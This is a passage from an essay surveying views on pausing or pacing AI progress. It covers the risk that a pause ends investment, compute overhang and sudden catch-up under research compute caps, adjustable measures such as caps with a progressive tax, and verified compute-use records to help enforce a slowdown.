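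wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues against any pause. Progress depends on a surge of investment, and markets take fright easily, so a pause would probably end the surge and could prevent superintelligence from ever arriving. On this view, stopping is the irreversible act. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, takes the opposite view, that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She considers the cost of stopping too much tiny compared with the cost of stopping too late.

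Another common objection is that progress would resume too quickly after a pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this would happen only if progress could catch up with where it would have been, and either the restriction ended suddenly or developers evaded it. A rapid catch-up could happen if companies kept building data centres during the pause, while the collapse in investment that wolajacy describes could happen if they stopped. A cap on computing power for research makes the collapse less likely, because customers keep paying, but it makes a sudden catch-up more likely. A company that went from a 15% cap back to using 64% of its computing power for research could more than quadruple its research computing overnight. Lifting the cap in steps would avoid most of that jump.

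Some people would prepare ways to slow AI progress before deciding how much to use them. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing eventually and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable measures, such as a hard cap on computing power for research, with a progressive tax on use below the cap. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, but that more preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective.

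These positions overlap more than they appear to. Larsen and Dean's verified records of computing use would help to enforce a pause, a cap or a waiting period, and would let a company prove to its rivals that it had slowed down. Companies could begin keeping these records without slowing their research. But the records would take time to build and test, so a government that requires them only once it wants a slowdown will have to start the slowdown without a reliable way to check compliance.
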